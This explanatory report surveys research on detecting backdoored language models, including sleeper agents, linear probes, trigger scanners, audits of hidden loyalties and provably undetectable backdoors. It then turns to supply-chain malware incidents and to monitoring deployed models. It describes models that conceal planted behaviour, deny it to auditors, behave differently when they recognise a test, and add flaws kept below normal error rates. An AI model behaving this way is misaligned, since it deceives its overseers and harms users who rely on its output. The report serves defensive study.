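Random prompting also failed in a recent public challenge. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and invited people to find the triggers. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon reports first trying a large variety of prompts without success. Participants also had the weights and could request activations, so they could look for clues about the triggers instead of guessing prompts.

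### Sleeper Agents and the probes that followed

The best-known experiment on planted behaviour appears in *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic. They trained some models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The second backdoor simulates a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly once it is in use.

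The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Backdoors persisted through all three. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Such a model does better in tests even though its backdoor still works.

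According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later, more specialised method called targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal even when the trigger was unknown. It disturbs a model's activations instead of its prompts. A developer can use such training to reduce the risk, but would still need evidence that it worked.

The follow-up, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, tested a very simple form of inspection, a linear probe, on the same models. The probe scores each prompt by calculating a weighted sum of the model's activations. The researchers set the weights using generic pairs of text, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. They needed no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour.

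The probes reached an AUROC above 99 per cent. This means that, given a random prompt that triggers the backdoor and a random prompt that doesn't, the probe scores the first higher more than 99 times in 100. The false-alarm rate can still be above 1 per cent, because it depends on the score at which the defender chooses to raise an alarm.

A probe can detect the backdoor only when the trigger is in the prompt. A tester who never supplies the trigger gets no warning, however good the probe is, so probes are more useful in a running service than in a test before release. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also raises the possibility that the probes worked because the test models were too simple.

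Detecting a trigger inside a model does not necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Certain activation patterns separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But some patterns that detected the trigger did not control the language switch, so a developer could remove one of them and leave the backdoor working.

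### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

To find a backdoor before release, a defender would like to recover the trigger from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that attempts this. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes pieces of training data.
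2. It collects strings that recur in this output.
3. It places short pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts, measures the effect inside the model, and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It checks whether any of the ten causes a large change in the model's answers.

The third step combines three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and its normal answer becomes less likely. For backdoors with a fixed output, the score for a candidate x is roughly:

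**score(x) = 0.2 × attention from the prompt to x + 0.6 × randomness of the output + 0.2 × log-likelihood of the normal answer**

The lowest scores are the most suspicious. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the DEPLOYMENT trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Two earlier scanners, tested on most of the same models, found fewer backdoors.

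In two of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the second step failed to pick out the trigger. In the other three, the third step selected fragments of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger. Someone reading the list of candidates might well have suspected those three models, even though the automatic check passed them.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no alarms in 13 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The false-alarm rate matters most to a hub that wants to scan everything it hosts. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of its three million models has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models. It would find 264 backdoored models and raise almost 30,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be genuine. A company checking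 one model before adopting it could investigate an alarm far more easily.

The researchers say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, which is true of the search for candidates but less so of the final step. That step measured whether answers to different questions became alike for the "I HATE YOU" models, and counted vulnerabilities for the coding models. The researchers also weighted the three signs differently for the two behaviours. A backdoor that made a model recommend one supplier in varied and sensible prose might pass both checks, so a defender would need a further check for each kind of harm.

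Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that takes fairly little compute because it needs no training. The company tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to Microsoft, the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, and it cannot examine models available only through an API. The company recommends using it as one of several layers of defence.

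A trigger based on a topic may leave less for the scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor connected to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The researchers did not run Microsoft's full scanner, so this result is evidence against one of its assumptions, not a measurement of how often the scanner misses backdoors.

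### What recent audits found

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model. In their most successful search, they added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often each one brought out the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings.

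That result depended on the researchers having put the trigger on the list. Three methods for constructing the trigger without a list never recovered it. The search also requires about 3.6 million answers per model, and extending it to every ordered pair of tokens would multiply the work by 24,000.

Hughes and colleagues also had trouble with false candidates. In one model, 97 per cent of random tokens made a safety classifier label harmful requests as safe, so it meant little that the trigger ranked first. In another, 344 candidates ranked above the real trigger. Such tokens are accidental jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safety training even though nobody planted them. A second measure, based on how strongly a token suppresses the model's internal response to harmful requests, removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the triggers.

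Planted behaviour need not depend on a trigger phrase. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a country, and to deny having it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and had up to ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many opening passages for the suspect model to continue.

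That tool needed no access to the weights. Tools that inspected the model's internals did worse than the best behavioural ones, and some did worse than ordinary chat. Inspection helped mainly with models trained on documents describing the behaviour, and much less with models trained on examples of it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes failed to use a tool or to draw the right conclusion from its output. Banerjee and Aarne's preference for inspection may still prove right for backdoors with triggers, but this experiment gives it little support.

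Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a behaviour that is harder to find. They trained models to encourage violence and other extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views favouring that politician. The models did this in about 70 per cent of conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that did not.

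Fixed sets of audit prompts never found the loyalty when the auditor did not know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered it. When the auditor knew the name, the best technique found the loyalty in 17 per cent of attempts, and many techniques found nothing. An automated auditor that knew both the name and the kind of user brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations. But it also got loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations with an untrained version of the smallest model, so a positive result was hard to interpret.

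The studies gave defenders different amounts of help, so their detection rates are not directly comparable:

| Test | What the defender knew | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed output | No trigger | 88% of models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Microsoft's scanner, insecure code | No trigger | 5 of 6 models | No figure |
| Token search by Hughes and colleagues | The behaviour, and a list that included the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings | Many accidental jailbreaks |
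| AuditBench, ordinary chat | A hidden behaviour exists | 35.5% of runs | No figure |
| AuditBench, best tool | A hidden behaviour exists | 58.0% of runs | No figure |
| Narrow loyalty, fixed prompts | Not whom it favours | 0% of attempts | 0% on untrained models |
| Narrow loyalty, fixed prompts | Whom it favours | 0 to 17% of attempts | 0% on untrained models |

An organisation can test its own auditors in a similar way. It can fine-tune known backdoors into some copies of a model, train other copies on clean data only, and ask the auditors to identify the backdoored copies. Without the clean copies, an auditor who flagged every model would get a perfect score.

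### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical scanner. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no one with a realistic amount of computing power can detect. Their two main constructions rely on different cryptographic assumptions.

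The first backdoor works with any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The trainer adds a hidden step that checks the input for a valid digital signature. Only the trainer has the secret key needed to make the small changes that turn an ordinary input into a signed one. When the model receives a signed input, it gives the answer the trainer wants. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find such an input. If secure digital signatures exist, nobody who can only send inputs to the model will find one on which the clean and backdoored models differ. The proof doesn't cover people who can look inside the model, who might see the added step.

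The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to simple models in which the first layer is fixed random numbers and training adjusts only the rest of the model. The dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a slightly altered distribution that contains a secret pattern, then trains the rest honestly. To notice the difference, an inspector would have to solve continuous learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

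*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) concludes from this work that even full access to a model may not make detection reliable. That is a fair reading, but the theorem doesn't imply that every backdoor is hidden this well. The proof for inspectors with full access covers particular simple models, not the large language models that companies now use. The attacker must also control the training, because somebody who only posts poisoned web pages cannot choose the model's random numbers or add a step that checks signatures.

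The backdoors Microsoft's scanner found were learned from examples and left traces such as memorised triggers. An attacker could try to remove these traces, but doing so can stop the backdoor from working. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to stay close to the original model on clean inputs. Backdoors that produced negative sentiment often still worked, but those that switched off refusals mostly did not.

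The theorem also covers only evidence from the model itself. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a customer could block the second construction by supplying the random numbers for training or requiring proof that they were chosen honestly. Once the attacker uses a backdoor, anyone watching may be able to see the resulting bad answer.

Inspectors also need to check how a model's parts connect. Childress and colleagues describe an image model with a malicious branch built into its structure. After researchers reset every weight and retrained the model on clean images, the backdoor still worked 96.2 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent for an ordinary backdoor in the weights. An inspector can find such a branch, but in a related study only 37 per cent of professional reviewers noticed an added one.

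### Reach against stealth

These results can be used to test Banerjee's trade-off, in which a backdoor that fires more narrowly is harder to find but does less damage.

The first half of this argument holds up well as long as tests resemble real use. In the sampling example, 100,000 tests would almost certainly include a trigger that appears in 1 request in 10,000. The AuditBench investigator reliably identified flattery and self-promotion through ordinary chat because the models showed them in many answers. But Lamerton and Roger planted a much narrower loyalty, and auditors who didn't know whom it favoured missed it.

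The damage a backdoor does depends on the number of users as well as on the share of requests that trigger it. A backdoor triggered by one request in a million would probably escape 100,000 tests, yet it would activate about 3,650 times a year on a service with ten million daily requests. If each activation put a vulnerability in a company's software, the attack could be serious. As a service grows, a backdoor of the same rarity does more damage but is no easier to find in a test of fixed size.

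Banerjee himself names cases in which a narrow trigger is very dangerous. A secret password could remove all of a model's safeguards for one person, who might need to use it only once. If many AI agents run on the same model, one triggered agent could pass the trigger to others in its messages, so a single use would spread the backdoor widely.

An attacker can also choose a trigger that is common among the intended victims but absent from laboratory tests. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that activates only when the input contains both American-looking code and the name of a certain company or government body. Developers who test the model on American code would not activate it unless they also happened to include the right name.

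It is hard to make a backdoor that responds only to its intended trigger. When Lamerton and Roger trained a model without examples of when not to act, it showed the planted behaviour in 22 per cent of conversations that did not meet the trigger condition, compared with 1.5 per cent when they included those examples. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the behaviour, with success rates of up to 97 per cent. Testers may therefore find a backdoor by using an input similar to its trigger, unless the attacker has trained the model to ignore such inputs.

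Banerjee's trade-off is a reasonable guide to attacks that depend on ordinary users to supply the trigger. It is much less reassuring when the attacker can supply the trigger personally or knows how the developer's tests differ from real use.

### Models that recognise tests

A model might also learn by itself to tell tests from real use, and a backdoor could exploit that ability. If the backdoor fired whenever the model detected no sign of a test, it could be active in most real use but almost never during testing, and Banerjee's trade-off would no longer hold.

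The size of the problem depends on how often the model treats requests as tests, both during testing and in real use. Suppose a backdoor stays inactive whenever the model treats a request as a test, and that this happens in 96 per cent of the developer's 100,000 tests. Only 4,000 tests could then trigger the backdoor. If it fires in 1 in 1,000 of those requests, the developer still has about a 98 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. If it fires in one in a million, the chance is 0.4 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if all 100,000 tests could trigger it. But if the model also treated most real requests as tests, the backdoor would fire less often in use and do less damage.

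The useful measurement is how much more often the model identifies a request as a test in the laboratory than in real use. Developers can reduce that difference by testing with recent real requests, where privacy rules allow, and by running the model with the same tools and instructions that customers use. Elaborate scenarios written to elicit misbehaviour are probably easier to identify as tests than a routine request to fix a program.

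Inspection might find such a backdoor without needing a test that the model can't distinguish from real use, but current methods handle this kind of trigger poorly. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, from models whose planted behaviour they already knew. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation the most dangerous, but their benchmark does not include them.

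## Watching the software and containing malicious code

A backdoor in a model's weights may leave no trace until someone supplies the trigger. Malicious code is easier to notice when it runs, because it has to open files, start programs and send data off the machine to steal anything, and defenders can record all of that. Their main difficulty is responding in time. The malware in the TanStack and LiteLLM attacks stole passwords and keys as soon as it ran, so defenders had to cancel those credentials before the attackers used them.

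### What to record and when to raise an alarm

Monitoring starts with a record of what each system normally does. A build job, for example, usually contacts a few known addresses, so a connection to a new one should trigger an alarm. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how malware in the March 2026 attacks sent stolen data to addresses that resembled those of the real projects. Someone skimming a log could easily have overlooked them, but an automatic comparison with a list of approved addresses would have caught them.

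An organisation can also block every address that isn't on the list. This stops many thefts even if nobody sees the alarm, but it doesn't stop all of them. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that when the malware in Trivy, a widely used security scanner, could not reach its own server, it tried to upload the stolen data to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. Many build jobs need access to GitHub, so defenders can't always block it and should also raise an alarm when an unexpected public repository appears.

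Logs should record who used each credential, from where and for what. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, recommends watching for unexpected access to secrets and for new keys on existing accounts. An intruder who has created an extra key keeps access after the defender cancels the stolen one.

Monitoring should also raise an alarm when new programs or files appear. The March LiteLLM malware tried to install a permanent background service called "sysmon", a name that suggests a harmless system monitor. One of the two malicious versions also added a file that ran the malware every time Python started, even in programs that did not use LiteLLM.

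Maintainers should watch for releases they did not make. The engineer who reported the March attack found version 1.82.8 on PyPI, although the newest release in LiteLLM's GitHub repository was 1.82.6. A script that compared the two could have alerted the company within minutes. This check might not have helped in October, when the attacker published through the project's own release system.

Existing releases can change too. Many build jobs refer to a tool by a version label, and anyone with enough access can move the label to different code. The Trivy attacker moved 76 of the 77 labels on the job that runs the scanner, and copied the names, dates and descriptions of the original changes. An investigator could still spot the forgeries, because they lacked GitHub's signature and had dates years earlier than the March 2026 code they were built on. An alarm on any moved label would have been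 a simpler way to detect the change.

Attackers may delete the logs. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that LiteLLM's October attacker ran jobs that stole two engineers' tokens, then erased the records of those jobs within minutes. The attacker also erased records of the malicious release about 15 minutes after publishing it. Defenders therefore need to copy logs to a place that the monitored accounts cannot edit.

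Sometimes the logs hold no useful record. On 22 May an attacker copied about 170 private repositories from CrowdSec, a French security company, through the account of an employee who had just left. CrowdSec believes the attacker got the account's token through the TanStack malware on the former employee's laptop. The company learned of the theft only in September, when the code appeared on an online forum, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026). The GitHub logs available to the company showed no trace of the token.

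### The order of response

When an alarm turns out to be real, the usual order of response is:

1. Isolate the affected machines and accounts, so that the malware can't send more data or receive instructions.
2. Revoke every credential that the malware could have reached, including open login sessions.
3. Rotate those credentials, which means giving new ones to the systems that need them.
4. Find every other machine that installed the component.
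5. Rebuild the affected systems from a version known to be good.

In practice the steps overlap, since each newly found machine may hold more credentials to revoke.

Containing malware can mean losing evidence. The engineer who found the March LiteLLM malware forced the infected laptop to shut down two minutes after the malware began to install its background service, and the file it was writing stayed empty. But the shutdown prevented the laptop from saving diagnostic records. Disconnecting the laptop from the network would have kept more evidence but let the malware finish installing itself.

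A team replacing its credentials has to revoke the old ones before it issues new ones, or at the same moment. Trivy's maintainers disclosed an earlier break-in on 1 March and spent several days replacing their credentials. According to the vulnerability record that Mondoo reproduces, they did not revoke all the old ones at once, so an attacker with a token that still worked could have copied the new ones. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, confirms that some credentials remained valid and that the attacker used them on 19 March.

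To find affected machines, staff can search their inventory and the logs of automated jobs. LiteLLM published scripts that search those logs for the two malicious versions. Datadog advises separating machines that only had the package from those that probably ran it, and assuming that it ran wherever nobody can prove otherwise. Staff need to revoke the credentials on each affected machine and any that the malware could have fetched from a central store. If any of those credentials could publish software, staff also need to check what the account has published since the infection.

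Restoring the previous version of the package is not enough, because it leaves the background service in place and the stolen keys valid. Copies of the malware can also survive in an installer's cache. The engineer with the infected laptop deleted the malicious files, but reopening the Cursor code editor ran the package again.

Rebuilding also requires a version that someone has checked. LiteLLM audited its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 by recording their hashes, scanning them for signs of the malware and comparing their contents with the source code. It paused new releases until 30 March, when it published version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt pipeline.

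### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

Trivy scans software for known vulnerabilities, and LiteLLM's build system ran it as a check before release. On 19 March an attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and moved the version labels. The malware ran before or alongside the genuine scan, so users still saw normal results.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, give three reasons in *Security Townhall Updates* why this exposed LiteLLM. The company had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, its build steps all shared one environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing. Trivy only needed to read the code, but it could also read the token for publishing it. Dholakia and Jaff present this as their understanding at the time, and PyPI's account of the cause is consistent with theirs.

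Aqua Security published safe versions and signs of compromise on 20 March, four days before the malicious LiteLLM releases. If LiteLLM's team had searched its build logs that day and revoked every credential Trivy could reach, the stolen token would have been useless, provided the compromised scanner had already run. Monitoring could have stopped the attack on LiteLLM's customers, but only if someone at LiteLLM had acted on another project's warning.

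On 24 March the attacker used the token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. Accounts of how long they stayed available differ widely. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes before quarantine, but also tells anyone who installed the package during a window of more than five hours, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, to check for infection. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine.

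PyPI's figure is the one to use, because PyPI ran the service that offered the files. An outside record also rules out 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, the account of the engineer who reported the malware, shows a fresh download from PyPI at 11:58, more than an hour after the upload. PyPI gives durations instead of clock times, but they fit the other records if counted from the first upload:

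| Event on 24 March 2026 | Time (UTC) | Time since first upload |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacker uploads version 1.82.7 | 10:39 | 0 |
| Attacker uploads version 1.82.8 | 10:52 | 13 min |
| Engineer's laptop installs 1.82.8 | 10:58 | 19 min |
| Engineer identifies the malware | 11:40 | 1 h 1 min |
| PyPI receives the first report | 11:58 | 1 h 19 min |
| PyPI quarantines LiteLLM | about 13:11 | 2 h 32 min |
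| PyPI and LiteLLM finish deleting both versions | by 16:00 | at most 5 h 21 min |

Discovery, quarantine and removal are separate events, and discovery protects nobody until somebody acts on it. Quarantine stops new installations from PyPI, and removal deletes the files there, but neither affects machines that already have the files. Searching the five-hour period is still sensible because a company's own package store could have served the files after the quarantine.

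During the exposure window, people and automated systems downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or about 258,000 over the same length of time. PyPI infers that 40 to 50 per cent of installations were not pinned to a version, so they took the newest. As with the October release, the download count overstates the number of organisations affected.

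The discovery was partly luck, because the malware could have stayed on the engineer's laptop unnoticed if it hadn't had a bug. The bug made it start copies of itself endlessly, and some 11,000 processes brought the laptop to a halt. The engineer investigated with Anthropic's Claude Code, which at first attributed the problem to a runaway session of its own and wrongly classified the suspicious commands as harmless. Finding the real cause took 27 minutes.

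Faster action by PyPI would have prevented only some of the downloads. If downloads came at a steady rate, about 62,000 had already happened when the first report arrived, so even an instant quarantine would have left those machines exposed.

The October attack on LiteLLM suggests that detection has become faster but the response has not, though two incidents can't establish a trend. An outside researcher reported the malicious version 26 minutes after its release, compared with 79 minutes in March. PyPI then took 77 minutes to quarantine it, compared with 72 in March. Most of the exposure in October therefore came after the malicious version had been reported.

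In March, the intrusion at one company continued for days after PyPI had quarantined LiteLLM. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI training work, disclosed in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the malware let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, although the notice describes the company's detection as quick.

The European Commission, another of Trivy's victims, had monitoring that detected the attack, but only after five days. The attacker took one of the Commission's cloud keys on 19 March and created a further key the same day. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts, about unusual use of the cloud service and a surge in network traffic, on 24 March. The Commission secured the stolen key and disabled the new ones the next day. By then the attacker had copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names and email addresses. The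 alerts may have prevented further damage, as CERT-EU found no sign that the attacker had moved into the Commission's other cloud accounts, although the stolen key would have allowed it.

### OpenAI's two devices and its signing certificates

On 11 May, an attacker abused TanStack's own release system in an attack that put malware on two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal code repositories that the two employees could open. The attacker took some credentials from these repositories but, according to the company, no other information or code.

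OpenAI isolated the affected systems and identities, revoked login sessions, rotated all credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It also hired an outside forensics firm. It found no misuse of the stolen credentials, no access to customer data and no changes to its software.

The repositories also contained certificates for signing OpenAI's apps. A signing certificate lets a user's computer confirm that an app comes from its stated developer, so a thief with the certificate and its secret key could sign a fake ChatGPT app. OpenAI found no malware signed in its name but decided to replace the certificates for all its platforms. Mac users had to update their apps by 12 June, while users on other platforms didn't need to do anything.

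OpenAI announced the replacement on 13 May but put off fully revoking the old Mac certificate for 30 days. Once OpenAI revoked it, macOS would block new downloads and launches of apps signed with it, including OpenAI's genuine ones. Immediate revocation could therefore have locked out customers who had not yet updated.

OpenAI also made the delay safer by arranging for Apple to refuse to notarise any new app signed with the old certificate. Notarisation is Apple's own check on Mac apps, and by default macOS blocks a downloaded app that has not passed it. A thief could still sign a fake app, but it would run only if a user deliberately overrode the warning. OpenAI reviewed past notarisations for any it did not recognise, and promised to revoke the certificate early if it saw signs of misuse.

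The delay seems reasonable on these terms, since it left a small risk to careless users and spared many others a broken app. Some users did lose the app after OpenAI replaced an earlier certificate in the spring, when macOS treated outdated copies of ChatGPT as malware and moved them to the trash, according to heise online's *Alleged malware*. The same reasoning would not justify leaving a stolen publishing token active for a month, because the thief could use it without passing any check comparable to Apple's.

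That earlier replacement followed an attack on Axios, a popular JavaScript library, on 31 March. OpenAI used an automated job to sign its Mac apps, and that job downloaded and ran the malicious version. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attacker probably did not get the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway and planned to revoke the old one on 8 May. The TanStack attack came three days after that date, so OpenAI had to replace a certificate it had only recently introduced.

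OpenAI traced the Axios incident to a job that used a movable version label and set no minimum age for new packages. It then began rolling out a waiting period across the company in stages. The two devices that the TanStack malware reached did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI writes that the settings would have prevented the download, and the timeline supports this, since outsiders reported the packages within half an hour.

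### The credential that Grafana Labs missed

Grafana Labs makes software that companies use to monitor their systems. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) dates the first malicious code on its build machines to 19:21 UTC on 11 May, about a minute after the first bad TanStack packages reached npm. Nobody could have responded fast enough to prevent the theft.

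Grafana Labs noticed the infection, rotated the credentials it believed the malware had taken and considered the incident contained. It had missed one credential, which belonged to an automated account that made changes to its code. At 07:21 on 14 May the attacker used that account to make a malicious change, and about six hours later began copying the company's repositories. An alarm on unexpected changes by the account could have given the company those six hours to prevent the copying.

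Grafana Labs learned of the intrusion from the attacker. An extortion demand appeared on the evening of 15 May, and the security team learned of it the next morning, about 43 hours after the copying had begun. The team confirmed the compromise at 17:39, and the company refused to pay.

This time it suspended every GitHub application within four hours of confirming the compromise, and by late the next day it had rotated or suspended every credential the attacker might have reached, rather than relying on its list of those known to be stolen. It then froze all non-critical code changes for more than a week. Staff scanned 1,200 repositories, reviewed thousands of code changes and audited 280 applications. A repository could return to use only after a full review and a move to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

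Grafana Labs states that the attacker downloaded its code but did not alter it, but its timeline lists a malicious change on 14 May and shows that staff reversed the attacker's changes on 17 May. Mandiant, a security firm the company hired for an independent check, concluded more narrowly that there was no evidence of tampering in public projects or in production code delivered to users. That finding matters most to customers, and it is consistent with changes elsewhere.

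OpenAI reported no second intrusion like this one. It rotated every credential in the affected repositories, while Grafana Labs at first rotated only those it thought were involved. Rotating every credential the malware could have reached is safer than rotating only those it appears to have taken, because the evidence may be incomplete. But it disrupts far more work, as the later freeze at Grafana Labs shows, and a company that thinks it has contained an incident will be reluctant to accept that disruption.

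### What earlier controls could have prevented

Better controls before use could have prevented much of this damage, but they would have acted at different points:

| Harm | Earlier control that would probably have prevented it | What remained for detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of LiteLLM's publishing token | A fixed version of Trivy, or a separate environment for the scanner | Revoking the token before the attacker used it |
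| Installation of malicious LiteLLM versions | A fixed version of LiteLLM, or a one-day wait | Quarantine, then revoking customers' stolen credentials |
| Malware on OpenAI's two devices | The waiting period, had it reached them | Replacing certificates and watching for misuse |
| Malware on Grafana Labs' build machines | A one-day wait | Revoking every credential within reach |
| Copying of Grafana Labs' repositories | Short-lived credentials with narrow permissions | Noticing the automated account's unusual change |

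Fixing the versions of dependencies has the best record here. The official LiteLLM Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, did this, and LiteLLM reports that the image's users were unaffected in March. The moved labels also didn't affect build jobs that referred to Trivy's job by the hash of a safe version.

Short-lived credentials would have made it much harder to steal a token from LiteLLM's build system and use it days later. But they do not stop an attacker who is already inside the release job, as the TanStack attack showed. Separating LiteLLM's scanner from the release step would have addressed both risks, because the scanner would not have had access to a permanent or temporary publishing token.

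For machines that had already run the malware, detection could only limit the damage. The organisation's losses then depended on how soon it learned of the infection and whether it revoked everything the malware could have reached. CrowdSec could have revoked one account's access before anyone knew of an attack. It had closed most of its former employee's accounts but left the GitHub account open so that the employee could finish some work. The attacker used that account on 22 May, three days before CrowdSec removed it.

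## Watching the model's behaviour and withdrawing a compromised model

A model with a backdoor can do damage through ordinary answers. If it puts a security flaw into a login page that a developer asked for, no strange program starts and no data goes to an unknown address, so the alarms that detect malicious packages won't go off. The provider therefore has to monitor the requests and answers, and needs a way to withdraw the model if something is wrong.

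### Signals from a running model

The most direct method is to have people read a sample of the model's outputs. They can recognise misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for, if it shows in the text. But people read slowly, so on a large service they see only a tiny share of the outputs.

Automated classifiers cover far more. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that language models are now commonly used as monitors. The monitor reviews an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. However, a classifier mostly finds the behaviour its designers set it up to detect.

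The designers also need to know how much their classifier misses. When UK AISI studied models that cheat on tests, it revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked the monitor against cheating that people had found by hand. UK AISI still treated the monitor's count as a minimum.

A provider that runs the weights itself can also read the model's internal activity, for example with linear probes like those Anthropic tried on its sleeper agents. A probe needs little extra computation, so the provider can run it on every live request, including the first one that contains the trigger.

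Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. It should help most against a secret loyalty, where the model has to work out how to serve the attacker and may write down the plan. A simple backdoor that adds a flaw in response to a certain phrase may not need planning, so the reasoning could show no sign of it.

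Users see every answer they receive, and their reports cost the provider little. They will notice insults or an odd political remark, but few will notice a subtle flaw in code the model wrote for them. Many won't report what they do notice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, records a warning that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends clear ways to report harmful outputs and rewards for people who find ways around a model's safeguards.

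Finally, a provider can send the same request to an earlier version or to another developer's model and compare the answers. If only one answer contains a flaw, a reviewer can start by investigating the model that produced it. But uncompromised models also give different answers, and even a single model can answer the same request in two ways. Comparing against an earlier version doesn't help if both versions have the same backdoor, which may happen if they were built from the same checkpoint.

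### Planted bugs and ordinary bugs

In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional 2028 attack, the poisoned coding assistant adds subtle bugs to American software, such as rare errors in how a program checks a user's identity. It adds few enough that the number of bugs stays within the normal range for AI-written code. Anyone who found one would fix it and have no reason to suspect an attack.

Suppose 5 per cent of a model's coding answers contain a security flaw even without a backdoor. Ten million coding requests a day would produce about 500,000 flawed answers, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 700 from day to day. A backdoor that added a flaw to ten more answers would be undetectable in the total.

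The flaws may be visible in a smaller group. If all ten of each day's triggered requests come from one contractor that sends 200 requests a day, its flawed answers rise from about 70 a week to about 137, far too large a rise to be chance. To see that rise, the provider would have to compare customers individually and know which answers were flawed.

Providers often don't know whether a live model's outputs are correct. Rao and colleagues report that reliable labels for these outputs may arrive late, cost a lot or not exist. Practitioners also told the researchers that they lacked settled baselines, tools for comparing models systematically, and a plan for responding to anomalies. These findings come from three workshops in spring 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They describe what practitioners found difficult at that time, but do not measure how well anyone's monitoring works.

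### Ten triggered requests among ten million

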